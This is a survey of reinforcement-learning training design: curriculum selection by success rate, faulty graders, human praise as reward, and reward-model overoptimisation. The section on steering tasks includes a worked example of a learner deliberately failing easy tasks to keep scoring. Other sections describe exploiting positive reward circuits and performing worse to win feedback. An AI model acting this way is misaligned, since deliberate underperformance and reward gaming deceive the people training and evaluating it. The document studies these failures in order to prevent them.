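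*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) gives the general rule that a task type's actual share of training is proportional to its planned share multiplied by the fraction of its groups with mixed results. As the model improves, a task type can therefore enter the training mix and later leave it, even though the trainer's settings stay the same. Trainers need to log the discarded groups to know what the model actually trained on.

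A fixed number of attempts works worst for hard problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling confines training to a narrow band of medium difficulty, and proposes giving hard problems more attempts instead. At a 5% success rate, eight attempts include at least one success 34% of the time, and 32 attempts do so 81% of the time. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) objects that when the filter replaces all-wrong groups, training lowers the probability of the average remaining wrong answer more strongly, but raises that of the average right answer about as much as before. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid its observed mistakes more than to repeat its rare successes. The imbalance is only in the averages, because the advantages within each group still add up to zero.

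Several methods from 2026 use more than the model's current success rate to choose tasks. *PAC* (2026) trains one model on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, and chooses among them by combining the size of the advantage with recent progress. Without the progress signal, the selector kept choosing logic puzzles that the model had nearly mastered, and the model's accuracy fell most on two mathematics tests. Without the advantage signal, the model lost accuracy on AIME problems and a coding test, where scores rise slowly and progress is hard to measure.

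McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) point out in *Manifold Bandits* that the selector affects what it is measuring, because practice on one problem changes how much the model can learn from related problems. Their method groups problems by the similarity of the model's internal representations, so that a result on one problem updates the estimates for similar problems. They found trade-offs between the strength of the learning signal, the variety of problems and their relevance to the final test, and concluded that choosing problems by difficulty alone is not enough.

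All these methods depend on knowing the success rate, which takes more attempts than trainers usually make. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model on 1,023 mathematics problems and called a problem hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. When they measured the same model twice, with 8 to 16 attempts per problem, only 63% to 73% of the problems rated hard in either measurement were rated hard in both. They project that 90% agreement would take 242 attempts per problem.

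Because of sampling error, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Chakma and colleagues looked at 218 problems that an earlier selection rule would exclude because the model had earned no reward on them in at least one training run. The model solved 116 of these at least once in a later round of 128 attempts.

Some trainers use a second model to predict which problems will be informative. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains this selector to predict how much the rewards will vary within a group, because a predicted success rate can be misleading. If the selector cannot distinguish problems the model being trained always solves from equally common ones it never solves, it will predict a 50% success rate for all of them, though none would give any signal.

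### How a learner can steer its tasks

When success leads to harder tasks, a learner can sometimes earn more reward overall by failing some of the easy ones. In an invented example, not taken from these studies, a learner gets one point for each success. It can always solve easy tasks if it tries, and it solves hard ones 20% of the time. Two successes in a row move it to hard tasks permanently.

Over 100 tasks, an earnest learner solves the first two and moves up. It then solves 20% of the remaining 98, for an expected 21.6 points in total. A learner that deliberately fails every second easy task never succeeds twice in a row, so it stays on easy tasks and scores 50. Each success followed by a failure is a positive circuit, because it returns the learner to where it started with one more point.

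Whether training teaches this trick depends on which rewards count towards each action. A myopic learner, credited for each task separately, loses a point by failing an easy task and gains nothing. If later rewards count too, the trick can increase the learner's total discounted reward. In an endless run of tasks, it does so when the discount factor is above about 0.72.

The trainer can also raise the reward for hard tasks. If success on a hard task is worth five points, the earnest learner earns an average of 2 + 98 × 0.2 × 5 = 100 points, twice as many as the learner that fails on purpose. Honest effort earns more whenever success on a hard task is worth more than about 2.45 points.

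A gentler promotion works as well. If the learner could solve half the harder tasks, earnest effort would earn 51 points against 50. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rule that aims for this:

next difficulty = current difficulty + β × (success rate − target)

With β = 2 and a target success rate of 50%, eight successes in eight attempts raise the difficulty by one level, and two in eight lower it by half a level. The rule brings every learner back to about that rate, so a learner that holds back scores about the same as one that tries. This removes the reward for failing on purpose but does not penalize it.

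Standard GRPO scores each answer only against other answers to the same problem, so a deliberate failure gets a lower advantage than a success. The advantages in each group add up to zero, so easy problems give no more total advantage than hard ones. A learner could still gain by failing deliberately if one training episode contains several tasks and earlier results determine later ones. For instance, Matiisen and colleagues' teacher algorithm brings back any task on which the score is falling, so a learner whose current answers are also credited with rewards from later tasks could get more easy tasks by letting its score on them drop.

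There is evidence that people game adaptive teaching. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) observed school pupils using mathematics tutoring software. Some asked for hint after hint until the program gave them the answer, or guessed rapidly until it accepted one. These pupils tended to learn less. They faked success to get through the material, while other learners might fail on purpose to stay on easy tasks. In both cases, the software's record no longer reflects what the learner can do.

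Another learning agent can also set a machine learner's tasks. In asymmetric self-play, which Matiisen and colleagues credit to Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2017), one agent, Alice, acts in an environment, and a second, Bob, tries to repeat or reverse what she did. This produces new tasks without a person writing them. Matiisen and colleagues caution that it mainly helps exploration and may not help with the task the trainer cares about.

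A setter rewarded only for the learner's failures could set impossible tasks. PAIRED (Dennis and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by adding a second learner and rewarding the setter for the gap between the two learners' scores. The setter gets no reward for an impossible task because both learners fail. But a learner that failed easy tasks on purpose would widen the gap on those tasks, leading the setter to set more of them. Newer methods train language models to write problems for other language models, and *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) reports that these methods aim for moderate difficulty. In all these systems the learner's results shape its tasks, so a learner could steer which tasks it gets, though this is not evidence that any learner has deliberately failed.

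### Faulty graders

Selecting tasks by the learner's success rate might concentrate training on tasks with faulty graders. No published study appears to have tested this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors published up to September 2026 and reports no such test.

The filter can increase the share of training problems that have faulty graders. Suppose a model has mastered 900 of 1,000 problems and solves the other 100 half the time. The graders for 50 of the mastered problems wrongly reject one correct answer in five, at random, and the other graders make no mistakes. With eight attempts per problem, the filter discards the 850 mastered problems with accurate graders, because every attempt succeeds. It keeps about 42 of the 50 with faulty graders, because their results look mixed, and about 99 of the 100 that the model is still learning. Problems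 with faulty graders were 5% of the pool but are about 30% of the training data. The model's answers to those problems are all correct, so it can learn only the graders' mistakes from differences in their scores.

Other kinds of error would have less effect, or the opposite effect. If an answer key is wrong and the model never gives the key's answer, every attempt fails and the filter removes the problem. Errors that affect every attempt in a group alike also make the group's results agree. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which grading failures were substantially correlated across eight attempts at the same problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of this. They also report a grader that wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Such a grader would make hard problems look harder and could push some out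 of the middle band.

In the closest experiment, from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced half the answer keys in a mathematics dataset with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. They suggested that dynamic sampling might filter out some of the resulting errors, but DAPO, which uses it, was not consistently better than plain GRPO on the same data. All the improved algorithms they tried scored 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points lower than plain GRPO with correct keys. However, DAPO differs from GRPO in more than its filter, and one cannot tell from final accuracy whether the filter favoured the problems with wrong keys.

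Supervised learning offers a parallel. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) tested methods that choose the examples with the largest loss or gradient. These methods sped up training on handwritten digits with clean labels, but their performance fell under all three kinds of label noise tested. A mislabelled digit keeps a high loss as long as the model predicts the true digit, so these methods keep choosing it.

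Trainers have some ways to look for such tasks. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* sends a task family for human review if its score from a judge model rises while its score from an expert or a separate judge stays flat. This could catch a learner exploiting the judge, but it would miss random rejections on a mastered task, because the score does not rise there.

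A selector that measures progress as well as difficulty is more likely to catch tasks with faulty graders. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) runs a short period of trial training and gives little weight to tasks on which the reward stays flat or falls. If the model has mastered a problem but the grader rejects one correct answer in five, the measured success rate would stay at 80% and the problem would lose most of its weight. A sound problem that the model is slow to learn would also lose most of its weight, so the method keeps a small chance of choosing every task.

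## Deciding how the learner should read praise and punishment

When a person trains a robot by watching it move and pressing one key for praise and another for punishment, the developer has to decide how the learner should interpret these signals. The learner can treat them as reward and look for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible over time. Or it can treat each signal as a comment on its last action, repeating what people praise and dropping what they punish.

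If f(s, a) is the trainer's feedback for action a in state s, the two readings give these rules:

Reward: choose the action with the highest f(s, a) + γ × (the best discounted total that can follow)

Comment: choose the action with the highest f(s, a)

The rules agree when the discount factor γ is 0 or when the learner makes only a single choice, such as which of two levers to press. They can disagree when an action leads to a state where the learner can get more praise.

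Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that learners should read praise and punishment as information about how to act, rather than as rewards and penalties in themselves. In one of their examples, a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences. A student who wrote that way only to collect praise would stop once the mentor no longer read the work. But people expect the habit to last, because they expect the student to take the praise as information about good writing.

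Treating feedback as a comment on each action makes more work for the trainer, who has to judge every one. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that a far-sighted learner could learn from much simpler feedback, such as 0 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. It might even find a better route than the trainer knew. Whether this works in practice depends on the feedback people actually give.

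### Circuits that pay

A far-sighted learner can go wrong when feedback contains a positive circuit, like the dog's routine of jumping up at guests and then sitting for a treat. Knox and Stone connect this problem to earlier work on reward shaping, in which a designer adds small rewards along the way to speed up learning. They cite Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), whose agent had to learn to ride a simulated bicycle.

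Suppose a cyclist has to reach a distant goal and earns a point for every metre nearer but loses none for riding away. A lap of a circle 10 metres across takes the cyclist about 10 metres nearer and then 10 metres back. Each lap earns about 10 points, so the cyclist can keep scoring without ever arriving. If the designer also deducts a point for every metre further away, a lap earns nothing overall.

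*Potential-based shaping*, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), turns this repair into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be minus the distance to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Take γ = 1 and a circuit through three states, A, B and C, and back to A. The extra rewards add up to

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

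Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero for a circuit of any length.

With γ below 1, the discounted sum of the extra rewards after n steps is γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), because the terms in between still cancel. In an endless run, the first term shrinks to zero, so the total is −Φ(first state) whatever route the learner takes. The same is true of a run that ends in a state with zero potential. The extra rewards therefore can't make going in circles more attractive than it was without them.

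A person could get a similar effect by punishing each step back as hard as they praised the step forward, but most people do not seem to train this way.

### What far-sighted learners do with human praise

Knox and Stone had already developed TAMER, a method that reads feedback as comment. It works as follows.

1. TAMER spreads each signal over the learner's most recent actions, since people take a fraction of a second to react.
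2. It fits a model that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for each action in each state.
3. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

A TAMER learner is myopic, much as a language model in standard RLHF is myopic from one prompt to the next. To see what a far-sighted learner would face, Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had trained TAMER learners, 27 on the video game Tetris and 19 on *mountain car*, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one.

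Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose learners could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment.

With so much praise about, some circuit is likely to pay. If it pays an average of 0.5 per step, then at a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99² + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

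A learner beside the goal that could also follow this circuit would finish the task only if the final reward were above 50. At a discount factor of 0.9, the circuit is worth 5, so a few quick presses of the praise key could outweigh it. At a discount factor of 1, the circuit's value has no limit, so no final reward is large enough to make the learner finish.

Knox and Stone first tested this on mountain car, using reward models fitted to the feedback of the 19 earlier trainers. They trained a new learner on each model at each of 15 discount factors, for 4,000 episodes each, ending any episode that reached 400 steps. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car used all 400 steps without reaching the top. At 0.99, 18 of the 19 models led to the same result.

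All 19 models also predicted more reward per episode at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. The learners had become better at the learning objective and worse at the task objective. One weakness of this test is that people gave the feedback to a myopic learner and might have treated a far-sighted one differently.

In a second experiment, people recruited online trained a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each person's robot used one of five discount factors and adjusted to their feedback as they gave it. Its planning method, VI-TAMER, recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step, so poor planning was an unlikely cause of failures.

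Results for 42 trainers showed the same pattern, with success falling as the discount factor rose, even though people adapted their feedback. All trainers of fully myopic learners gave more praise than punishment, while most trainers at discount factors of 0.99 and 1 gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and only the punishment key worked.

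Adapting was seldom enough, and 35 of the 42 reward models still contained a positive circuit at the end of training. A learner with a discount factor of 1 would repeat such a circuit forever. Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised also created one. At each discount factor, the trainers whose learners never reached the goal all gave a higher ratio of praise to punishment than the trainers whose learners reached it. A developer who judged the training by the amount of praise would therefore have picked the wrong learners.

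### Making the goal a way back to the start

In these tasks, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the learner received no further praise. Knox and Stone removed this disincentive by making the task *continuing*. A learner that reached the goal went straight back to the start, and its later rewards counted towards the actions that had taken it to the goal.

If a task never ends, a trainer who is generous with reward at every step does no harm to a learner that plans well. Suppose the trainer adds a bonus c to the reward for each step, and the discount factor is γ. In an endless task, this adds c/(1 − γ) to the total discounted reward, whatever the learner does. In an episode of T steps, it adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which grows with T, so the bonus encourages the learner to delay finishing.

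A continuing task still has circuits, but the trip to the goal and back is now one of them. The learner will prefer that trip if it brings more reward than the other circuits, as it should when the trainer praises useful steps most.

Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with this change and analysed 107 trainers. Learners with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now did about equally well. The 0.99 group had the highest rate of full success, though its lead over the more short-sighted groups was not statistically significant. Knox and Stone say this was the first time a far-sighted learner had succeeded with live human reward.

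The far-sighted learners had also learned more than a single route. Knox and Stone took the learners that people had trained successfully and started them from each of ten cells off the shortest path. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 learners reached the goal from all ten. Knox and Stone then blocked the usual route two cells below the goal. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. Learners with different discount factors may have visited different cells during training, so experience may partly explain the results, especially in the first test.

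The fix broke down when the learner could not plan over the whole grid. Most practical algorithms update the values of nearby states far more often than those of distant ones, because a large task has too many states to cover. Knox and Stone built a version of their learner with this local bias, and it needed an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for the full planner.

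They suspect that positive feedback is again responsible. Every cell starts with a value of zero, and praise raises the values of visited cells. Familiar cells then look better than unexplored ones, so the learner stays near them and the trainer never gets to praise the steps close to the goal. In mountain car, where the learner also had a local bias, making the task continuing helped at discount factors of 0.3 and above, but performance was still especially poor above 0.9.

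A trainer who gave only punishment would avoid positive circuits, because the learner would hurry to end the episode, but it would take whichever exit was nearest. Knox and Stone tested this in a grid with a pit closer to the start than the goal, where a learner under constant punishment would maximize its reward by repeatedly jumping into the pit. The full planner in the continuing task performed best in this grid too.

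In the episodic task, the learner with the local bias did better than the full planner, probably because it was worse at finding the circuits. Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for current applications and, for research, far-sighted learning in continuing tasks.

### Whether people notice the circuit

People might remove a circuit if they could see it clearly. Ho, Littman and colleagues tested this in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), using a virtual dog on a lawn of nine tiles. The dog had to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the corner, keeping off four garden tiles. After each step, people gave feedback on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (treats), with scolding at −0.5 and praise at +0.5.

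The experiment centered on a six-step circuit. The dog takes three correct steps along the path, turns down through two garden tiles and steps back onto the path where it started. A trainer who praises each good step and scolds each bad one would give four praises and two scoldings, for a total of 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1. A dog that treats this feedback as reward to collect would keep repeating the circuit, while one that treats it as comments on its steps would learn to stay on the path and go into the house.

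In the first experiment, 39 people judged single steps by 24 different dogs. For 36 of the people, the feedback on the steps of the circuit added up to a net reward, and the average total across all 39 was +1.20. Most also seemed to understand how a dog would see this, since 92% said it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback.

One large group of trainers praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. An equally large group praised any step onto the path, even one away from the house. The second style creates a simpler loop, because the dog can earn praise by walking back and forth.

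In the second experiment, 37 people taught one dog over eight simulated days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance so that it seemed to improve, then walked the circuit on the last day. People had reduced their praise as the dog got better, but 24 of the 37 still gave the circuit a positive total, and the average was +0.67.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues gave praise more time to fade by having 41 people watch a dog perform perfectly for seven days before it walked the circuit. Total feedback for the circuit then averaged +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Praise for correct steps along the path was still clearly positive, at about +0.43, so walking back and forth could still have earned a net reward.

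The dogs in these tests did not respond to feedback, which leaves open whether people would change their ways when a learner started to exploit them. To find out, Ho and colleagues ran three experiments with live learners and 180 people in each. Some people taught a learner that treated feedback as reward. Others taught one that treated it as evidence about what the teacher wanted, using the rule

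P(target behaviour | feedback so far) ∝ P(target behaviour) × P(feedback so far | target behaviour)

This learner estimates, for every possible target behaviour, how likely a teacher with that target would be to praise or punish each thing it has done. It has no reason to repeat a circuit just because the praise outweighs the punishment, since it treats the scoldings as evidence that the steps through the garden were wrong.

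Over ten simulated days, people taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path. Those teaching the learner that read feedback as evidence were much more likely to get it into the house. The reward collectors tended to stay outside, where they could keep earning praise. The results were similar when the dog made no random moves, and when people instead taught a virtual four-year-old to keep off a white carpet.

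The reward collectors could be taught. In simulations, a fixed teacher succeeded with every type by giving a large reward for entering the house from the path and moderate punishments for stepping into the garden or walking backwards. People did not move towards that strategy when their own was failing. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more praise to learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting praise.

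These were short sessions on a tiny lawn, and people with more practice might have caught on. Even so, the findings fit those of Knox and Stone, who saw trainers adapt without eliminating most of the circuits. A developer who wants a learner to accumulate human praise should not count on the trainers to prevent them.

### Feedback that depends on what the learner already does

TAMER avoids circuits by looking only at the next action, but it assumes that a given action always deserves the same feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that this assumption is wrong. They asked people to train a dog that had supposedly learned to be "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing certain tiles. For two rounds the dog behaved as described. In the third, however it had been described, it took the "alright"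 route, which avoided the tiles but was longer than necessary.

Everyone was now judging the same first step, on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 among people who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 among those who had watched an alright dog, and −10.8 among those who had watched a good one. People seemed to judge the step against what the dog usually did.

This resembles the advantage that GRPO calculates for each answer. In general, the advantage of an action is

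A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take in that state. The advantage therefore measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour.

Suppose the right action in some state is worth 10 and the wrong one 4.

| Chance of taking the right action | V | Advantage of the right action | Advantage of the wrong action |
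|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | +3 | −3 |
| 90% | 9.4 | +0.6 | −5.4 |
| 99% | 9.94 | +0.06 | −5.94 |

Praise for the right action fades as the action becomes a habit, and punishment for a lapse grows stronger. Feedback on the same action can also change sign. If a third action is worth 6, its advantage is close to +2 while the learner nearly always takes the wrong action, and close to −4 once it nearly always takes the right one. Feedback on the alright dog's first step changed from praise to punishment in the same way.

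When feedback matches the advantage, a learner can't keep earning net praise by repeating a circuit. Because V is the average of Q over the learner's own choices, the advantages in any state average zero when weighted by how often the learner takes each action. A dog that has made a habit of the six-step circuit therefore gets almost no net feedback per lap, while going into the house, which it has been passing up, now has a large positive advantage. This works only if the trainer tracks what the learner does and adjusts the praise to match.

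MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into a learning method called COACH (short for convergent actor-critic by humans). After each action, COACH changes the policy's settings θ by

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

where f is the feedback, α is the learning rate and ∇π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely. Praise makes the last action more likely and punishment makes it less likely. Dividing by π(a | s) keeps common actions from getting too much weight just because they come up more often.

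The proof that COACH converges relies on an existing policy gradient theorem, which requires the average feedback to equal Q(s, a) minus an amount that does not depend on the action. The advantage meets this condition, and so does the advantage plus a constant amount of praise. The constant does not change the average update because the action probabilities add up to 1, so raising one must lower the others. A trainer who adds the same extra praise to every action therefore does no systematic harm, although the individual updates become noisier.

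The guarantee covers only a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve, so a much better policy may exist. It also depends on the trainer giving the right kind of feedback. If someone praises the dog only when it enters the house, the basic update strengthens only that last step, even though the earlier steps have value because they lead there. The trainer also can't see the policy, so they have to estimate it from the learner's actions.

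Slowly fading praise doesn't necessarily break the guarantee, because extra praise cancels out if it goes equally to every action in a state. The guarantee can fail when people keep praising a familiar action more than its advantage warrants while giving less credit to a better one they have rarely seen. The experiments with dogs show that praise fades, but they don't show whether people correctly judge how much more praise one action deserves than another.

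MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. A trainer taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball or moving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how COACH worked, so the test is weak evidence of how well ordinary users would do with it.

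MacGlashan and colleagues set up a separate test to show what TAMER's fixed scale can cost. The trainer gave the TAMER robot a burst of rewards for staying still near the ball, and later rewarded it for moving towards the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. It then moved forward. TAMER had taken the weaker praise as a new, lower estimate of what staying still was worth. Under COACH, any praise for an action makes that action more likely. (Asking people to compare two attempts, in place of rating each one, also avoids the need for a steady scale.)

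The robot version of COACH differs from the basic update that the proof covers. It assigns feedback to actions taken about 0.2 seconds earlier and keeps a fading record of previous actions, so that one signal can strengthen a whole sequence. For the strongest reward, +4, the record fades by 0.01% per action. At 33 milliseconds per action, the record takes nearly four minutes to fade by half, longer than it took to teach any of the behaviours.

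### Performing worse to get more feedback

In MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment, trainers praised a behaviour if the dog had been behaving badly and punished the same behaviour if it had been behaving decently. Feedback that rewards improvement in this way could create a slower cycle, in which a learner that collects reward over many rounds gains by relapsing and then recovering. If the trainer punished the relapse as much as they praised the recovery, the two would cancel, as changes in potential do in potential-based shaping. Trainers who lean towards praise may not punish relapses enough to offset the praise for recovering.

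Basic COACH would not learn this trick, because it does not credit a relapse with the praise that follows. The robot version might in principle, since a +4 for recovering would also strengthen the bad actions just before it, but MacGlashan and colleagues do not report this happening.

There is evidence that an agent could get more feedback by performing worse. In an experiment by Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), trainers gave more feedback to an agent when it deliberately chose actions it rated as worse. The researchers had programmed the agent to do this; it had not learned to do so through training. For a learner that is short of guidance, the extra feedback could make up for a few bad moves. A learner that adds up its rewards would gain only if enough of the extra feedback was praise.

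## Collecting comparisons in rounds

A trainer can collect all the comparisons before training starts or keep collecting them as the policy changes. Labelling once is simpler, and the same labels can be used for many training runs. But the reward model then learns only from the starting policy's outputs, while reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards outputs that score higher than those. As the policy moves further from its starting point, its outputs become less like the ones the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores become less reliable.

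Labelling in rounds corrects the reward model's guesses through a feedback loop. If the policy finds an output that the reward model overrates, that output appears in the next batch of comparisons. People reject it, and the retrained reward model gives it a lower score. DAgger corrects a driving program in a similar way.

### Labels gathered only at the start

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested both approaches. In their full method, people compared video clips one or two seconds long while the reward model and the policy were both still learning. The rate of labelling fell as training went on, so each doubling of the training time received about the same number of labels. This produced a usable reward model early and saved some labels for behaviour that appeared later.

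They then removed parts of the method one at a time. For these tests, a program replaced the human raters and compared clips by the task's true reward. It supplied 700 comparisons for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari video game.

When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the policies performed poorly. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximized that part. In the table-tennis game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. They played extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots.

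The labels that led to those rallies were all correct. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few wins. Later clips would have let the trainer compare an endless rally with a winning shot.

Uneven labelling can cause a milder version of the same problem. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the program's labels or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggest that contractors' irregular pace may have concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. They attribute the policy's erratic progress on one robot task to a contractor who did not follow the usual schedule.

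### Choosing which pairs to compare

People can label only a small share of a policy's outputs, so the trainer also has to choose which pairs to show them. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons. They generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and sent people the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. This is similar to a learner querying the midpoint of the remaining interval, where the answer is hardest to predict.

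Choosing pairs by disagreement had mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call disagreement a crude approximation and say a trainer should ideally estimate how much each answer would improve the reward model.

Disagreement can be a poor guide to that. Models may disagree about two clips because the clips are almost equally good, in which case a person's answer is nearly random. Models can also agree and all be wrong. If all three give an exploit a 95% chance of beating an honest attempt, their disagreement is zero and the pair goes to the bottom of the list. A random sample would include the exploit about as often as the policy produces it, and the policy produces it more often as training reinforces it. It is therefore sensible to draw part of each batch at random as a precaution.

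### How overoptimisation grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the trainer labels only once. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They treated the large model's score as true quality, so they could see when the smaller models' scores stopped tracking it.

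They optimized against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Their results fitted two formulas:

Best-of-n: true quality = d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: true quality = d(a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and true quality starts at zero. The coefficient a sets the initial gain from moving away from that policy, and b sets how fast the gain shrinks. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is approximately ln n − (n − 1)/n.

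With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, true quality under best-of-n is d − 0.25d². Its slope is 1 − 0.5d, so it peaks at d = 2.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

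Picking the best of 16 answers gives 90% of the possible gain. Beyond about 148 answers, the one the reward model scores highest gets worse even though its score keeps rising, and at d = 4 the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on samples of up to 60,000, so the test included results they had not used to choose it.

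Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their scores stayed reliable for longer. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved the results, but training four times on the same labels did not. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but its true quality peaked at nearly the same distance.

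Gao and colleagues give two main reasons why the reward model's score rises more than true quality. The first is noise. If a score is true quality plus an independent error, selecting high scores also tends to select errors that raise the score. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, true quality rises on average by only half as much as the score.

Noise of this kind slows the improvement but cannot make true quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better across the training set, so the reward model learns to favour length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in that set, and the extra length no longer improves them. Fresh labels can correct this error because they cover the longer answers.

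Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from these methods. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that performance rises and then falls.

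The first formulas did not include the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K:

largest gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of ln M and K)

Once K passes roughly ln M, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this limit. They tested the dependence on M using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. A √ln M curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. For the smallest reward model, a ln M curve fitted about equally well.

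If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, 500 times as many labels would raise it by only 40%. However, the theory assumes that the trainer chooses pairs without knowing anything about their quality. Labelling in rounds lets the trainer choose later pairs in response to earlier results, a case that Aouad and colleagues leave open.

### What further rounds add

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict the benefit of labelling in rounds. Suppose the trainer splits a total distance d into k equal rounds and fits a new reward model before each one. Each round adds (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), so the total is

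true quality = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

The last term, bd ln k, is the gain over a single round. For the same total distance, two rounds add 0.69bd, a third adds another 0.41bd, and a fourth adds 0.29bd. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also leaves the loss from noise unchanged.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds with a small language model as the policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the original model in each round, the fourth round showed no such collapse.

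The trainer must first decide what to do with old labels. Pooling the labels from every round worked best. Using only the newest labels worked less well, and a sample of the same size drawn from all the rounds was only slightly better than that, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more labels. Training the reward model takes more compute each round as the pool grows.

The trainer also has to choose where the policy starts each round. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable option. When the policy continued from the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues think the long training made its outputs less varied, and that new labels could not undo this.

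They also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. Results improved steadily on average, but the runs that had gone most wrong did not recover. A trainer who wants to keep earlier progress therefore has to stop each round before the policy overoptimises. Restarting is safer but loses that progress.

For most methods, gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. These experiments used policies with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million, far smaller than those in commercial systems. They also used a simulated rater, which did not model fatigue or changing standards.

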